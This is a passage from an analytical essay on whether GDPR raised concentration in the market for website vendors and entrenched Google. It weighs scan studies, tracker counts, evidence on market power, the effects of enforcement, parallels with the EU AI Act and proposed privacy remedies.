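In the scans from France, vendor use and overall concentration were back at their starting levels 27 weeks after the deadline. Johnson and colleagues found lasting changes only in some categories:

| Category | Change in vendors per site | HHI before | HHI 27 weeks after | Change in points |
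|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | +0.3% | 145 | 146 | +1 |
| Advertising | −6.3% | 345 | 367 | +22 |
| Hosting | +5.0% | 1,890 | 1,862 | −28 |
| Audience measurement | −1.6% | 4,099 | 4,093 | −6 |
| Social media | −3.2% | 4,258 | 4,103 | −155 |
| Privacy compliance | +123.6% | 3,825 | 5,985 | +2,160 |

Advertising provides the strongest evidence of a lasting effect, since its HHI was still 6.3% above the starting level. But that difference is 22 points, only a quarter of the first week's rise. Social media had become less concentrated than before GDPR. Concentration rose sharply among privacy compliance vendors, but few websites used them.

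The link between concentration and personal data did not last either. In the first week, concentration had risen most among vendors that probably used personal data. By week 27, it was back to its old level among those vendors and 22% above its old level among the rest.

Johnson and colleagues warn against concluding that GDPR had no lasting effect. Vendor use had been growing by about 6% a year, so without the law the average site might have had 15 vendors by December instead of 14.6. Concentration fell during 2018 as websites added vendors, so without GDPR it might have dropped below its starting level. In that case, GDPR left concentration slightly higher than it would otherwise have been, even though it returned to its starting level. There are no earlier scans from which to estimate the size of this effect.

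Weak enforcement may also have contributed to the rebound, since websites that expected no penalty had little reason to keep their lists of vendors short. Regulators did not fine companies in this industry over their cookie practices until the end of 2020, and 21 of 30 national authorities said in a survey that they lacked staff, money or technical resources.

If this explanation is right, concentration should have risen again when websites came under more pressure. Johnson and colleagues kept scanning websites and looked at two such occasions. One came in August 2020, when the trade association IAB Europe retired the first version of its system for passing on users' consent choices. Websites that adopted the new version had to review their vendors one by one. Between 10 August and 31 October, vendor use fell by 7.1% and the HHI rose by 23.8 points from 162.3, almost as much as in the first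 week of GDPR.

This is a poor test of the effects of regulation. The industry wrote the new standard itself, and the change took almost three months, long enough for other causes to contribute. Google also agreed to join the system for the first time, which may have made its services easier to use just as websites were reviewing their vendors.

The second occasion provides more convincing evidence. France's regulator, CNIL, gave websites until 1 April 2021 to obtain explicit consent before loading cookies. In the four weeks around that date, vendor use fell by 3.6% and the HHI rose by 10.6 points (5.9%), from 179.4 to 190. Most of the rise, 9.3 points, came in a single week, which is hard to explain without the deadline. But the published results do not show which companies gained, and the data end in June 2021, too early to tell whether the rise lasted.

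An HHI of 190 is above the 2018 peak of 171, so concentration eventually rose well past its level before GDPR. Regulation may explain only part of this, because vendor use had already fallen in early 2020, before either event, and the set of websites the team could scan changed over the years.

### Later studies of tracking

The main study that disputes a rise in concentration is by Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*. They followed 294 websites from May 2017 to December 2019 using WhoTracks.me data, and compared EU websites with websites that they classed as outside GDPR's scope. They counted trackers, which are vendors' tools that collect data about users. The average number per website rose in both groups:

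| Websites | Before GDPR | After GDPR | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | 16.6 | 22.8 | +6.2 |
| Elsewhere | 9.3 | 19.4 | +10.1 |

Miller and colleagues estimate that GDPR reduced the number of trackers per EU website by 3.9, or 14.8%. The EU websites had 22.8 trackers, but would have had 26.7 if they had added as many as the other websites did. Trackers from companies with a high market share fell by 2.36 per website, while the fall for other companies was not statistically significant. Miller and colleagues conclude that GDPR did not increase concentration.

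Their figures don't support such a firm conclusion. The two groups of trackers add up to the total, so the two estimates must also add up to the total effect:

Effect on trackers from smaller companies: −3.95 − (−2.36) = −1.59

The best estimate is therefore that the smaller companies also lost trackers, and the study does not test whether the difference between 1.59 and 2.36 is statistically significant. It also does not calculate an HHI or report Google's share. The large companies together account for half of all trackers, so Google could have gained while others in the group lost.

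The comparison group is also a concern because its trackers more than doubled, far more than expected from the growth in vendor use before GDPR. Some of the increase may come from changes in how WhoTracks.me collected its data. When Miller and colleagues used 29,735 websites instead of 294, the estimated effect shrank to about one tracker per website.

More recent scans suggest that Europeans still encounter less tracking. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), which Google funded, compared visits to 420 popular websites from ten countries in January 2025, without clicking on consent banners. The websites made an average of 4.8 connections to trackers when visited from Germany or Spain and 9.7 when visited from the other countries. The study can't show that the law caused this gap, and without an earlier scan, it can't show whether Google's share changed.

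Much the same companies, Google among them, lead inside and outside the EU. *Exposed* (2025) examined individual users' browsing histories and found that, for 99.6% of the people in its sample, Google could track a larger part of the history than any other company. Google is clearly still dominant, but because it also leads where GDPR does not apply, its dominance is weak evidence that GDPR preserved its lead.

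### Market share and market power

Even a lasting gain in market share would not show that Google had more power over its customers or rivals. Johnson and colleagues write that websites' choices "entrench Google and Facebook", but they had no data on prices, costs or conduct. Revenue may have become more concentrated than the number of ties between websites and vendors suggests if vendors with a wide reach also earn more from each website, or less concentrated if they earn less.

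The usual argument for a link between market share and market power is that seeing more users lets a vendor target and measure ads better, which attracts more websites, which supply more data. SIEPR's *Balancing act*, a policy brief that Goldberg wrote for a Stanford research institute, argues that GDPR probably worsened existing concerns about market power because the largest vendors now collect a larger share of the data. But Google was on fewer websites after the deadline, so it probably collected less data from them. It would have gained power only if its rivals' larger losses made their products worse relative to Google's, and neither research team measured product quality.

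The way vendor use recovered is some evidence against entrenchment. By the end of 2018, websites had restored only a third of the vendor ties they broke in the first week. Most of the recovery came from websites starting to use existing vendors that they had not used before GDPR, so vendors could still win new customers. Google's ad platform may be an exception. Among websites that had used both Google's platform and a competing ad vendor before GDPR and had dropped one of them by December, 98.5% had kept Google. This figure, like the one for the first week, has no benchmark from before GDPR.

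The US court that ruled against Google in 2025 had evidence of a kind that these studies lack, such as the fact that Google's ad exchange had kept its fee at about 20% for more than a decade although competitors charged less. A company that can do this without losing customers has market power. But Google was already charging that fee years before GDPR, so the fee is not evidence that the law increased Google's power. Showing that GDPR protected Google's lead would require evidence that a rival would have cut into that lead without the law.

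### Regulation in general or GDPR in particular

The wider research on GDPR gives more support to the claim that regulation hurts small companies. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, reviewed that research five years after enforcement began. He is an author of one of the two main vendor studies, so the review is not an independent check on it. He found that most studies, though not all, report harm to companies, and that many find more harm to smaller ones. Some of the results are large:

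- The number of investment deals for EU technology start-ups fell by 26% relative to the United States.
- In British sectors that the privacy regulator scrutinized more closely, 12% fewer companies entered the market and 13% more left it, relative to other sectors.
- GDPR raised the cost of storing data by as much as a 20% tax would have.

Other studies in the review found little or no harm. News websites published as much new content as before, and the physical connections between internet networks did not change. One study found 30% more patents among IT service companies, though the estimate is imprecise. GDPR also created business for new companies. The number of privacy technology vendors grew almost eightfold between 2017 and 2023, to 368.

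Regulation could drive out small companies without entrenching the market leader. If compliance has a fixed cost, it is a smaller burden for any company with enough customers, including a medium-sized rival to Google, so several strong competitors could remain.

It is also unclear how much of the harm comes from GDPR's particular design. Johnson notes that studies can rarely separate the effects of its parts because they all took effect at once. The fines probably contributed. If the maximum fine had been based on European rather than worldwide turnover, websites with few European visitors might have made smaller cuts, and concentration might have risen less.

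Enforcement also varied by country. A multinational company deals mainly with the regulator of the country where it has its European headquarters, which gives it a reason to locate where the regulator is lenient. According to SIEPR, websites in countries with more lenient regulators were more likely to add vendors back and did so sooner.

Regulators can also make it riskier to choose a large vendor. By mid-2023, four regulators had ruled Google Analytics illegal because it sent Europeans' data to the United States. Amazon, Meta and Google had received the seven largest GDPR fines by September 2022. HEC Paris' *Did EU data laws really rein online tracking* reports that websites used fewer trackers after Google was fined €50 million in 2019, but that tracking later rebounded.

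The vendor data include counterexamples, such as native ads, where concentration fell. A law that limits the number of suppliers does not always favor the leader, because the result depends on which vendors customers value least.

### From privacy law to AI law

Politicians and officials who want lighter rules for AI often cite GDPR. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness for the European Commission, Mario Draghi argued that limits on storing and processing data make it harder to assemble large data sets for training AI, and that often only large companies, many of them from outside the EU, can afford to comply with EU digital rules. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that GDPR burdened smaller companies with legal costs, and warned that large incumbents might ask for AI safety rules that mainly benefit themselves.

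The legal scholar Anu Bradford disputes the broader version of this argument in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She attributes Europe's weakness in technology mainly to its fragmented market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty attracting foreign talent. If she is right, lighter regulation would not by itself produce European rivals to the large American companies. But her argument is about innovation, and it does not rule out that a particular law could help a market's leader.

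Most of these arguments concern the cost of compliance. The vendor studies instead suggest that customers may favor large suppliers when they share responsibility for their suppliers' conduct. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, creates some of the same incentives. It places duties both on companies that build AI systems for purposes it classes as high-risk, such as deciding who gets a loan, and on companies that use them. A bank using such a system has to follow the supplier's instructions, have people oversee the system and keep records of its operation, so it may prefer an established supplier with good documentation and a large legal department.

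But websites used many vendors, and Google's share rose because they mostly kept Google when they cut others. A bank that uses a single system to assess loans has no similar set of vendors to cut. The AI Act could still affect which supplier the bank chooses, but the vendor studies provide little evidence about that choice, because they mainly measured which existing vendors websites kept.

Other parts of the AI Act fall mainly on large developers. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks, like those behind chatbots) poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers of smaller models avoid these costs, which should help them compete. But because the threshold is based on computing rather than market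 share, a challenger that trains a large model to catch up with the leader has the same duties and fewer customers to help pay for them.

The AI Act also sets lower maximum fines for small companies. It caps their fines at a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower, while GDPR applies the higher of the two to everyone.

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine their developers followed a year later. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases until December 2027 at the latest. It is too early to measure how any of these rules affect market shares.

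The closest existing evidence is about GDPR's effect on AI companies. Johnson describes a survey in which AI start-ups reported that GDPR had led them to create new positions, shift resources and delete data. These are burdens, but the survey does not show that customers moved to larger suppliers.

### Proposed remedies

Johnson suggests that privacy-enhancing technologies could ease the conflict between privacy and the use of data. They let companies learn from data without seeing each person's record, for instance by adding random noise to the results or doing the calculation on the user's device. He also warns that these technologies could favor large companies, because individuals are harder to hide in a small data set.

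The best-known attempt in advertising was Google's Privacy Sandbox, a set of browser functions meant to replace third-party cookies in Chrome. Google made them generally available in 2023 and 2024, but announced in mid-2024 that it would leave the cookies on by default. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (2026) reports weekly scans of the 10,000 most popular websites over six months. Use of the functions was already declining before Google decided to retire many of them, and use of those it plans to keep is not growing. About 75% of websites still use ordinary third-party cookies. Even if Privacy Sandbox had succeeded, it might not have helped Google's rivals, because they would have depended on functions that Google designed and controlled.

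Another proposal is to let people refuse tracking once, in their browser, which then sends that refusal to every website they visit. Several US states require companies to respect one such signal, Global Privacy Control, and *Global Web, Local Privacy?* reports that the EU is moving toward adopting a similar one. These signals could weaken the advantage that well-known companies have when they ask for consent, but the evidence the paper cites for them concerns the number of cookies, not competition.

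Lawmakers can also impose extra duties on only the largest companies. The EU's Digital Markets Act, adopted in 2022, requires designated large platforms to obtain consent before combining personal data from their services. This rule targets the advantage GDPR may have given Google in using data within one company. Britain's competition and privacy regulators acknowledged in 2021 that their goals can conflict and promised to cooperate more closely.

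Stricter enforcement of GDPR would probably do more for privacy than any of these measures, but it could also increase concentration, as happened around CNIL's deadline. Regulators might limit this by investigating the largest vendors first, so that choosing one no longer looks safer. Researchers could test this by checking whether websites in the countries that ruled against Google Analytics switched to smaller competitors after the rulings.
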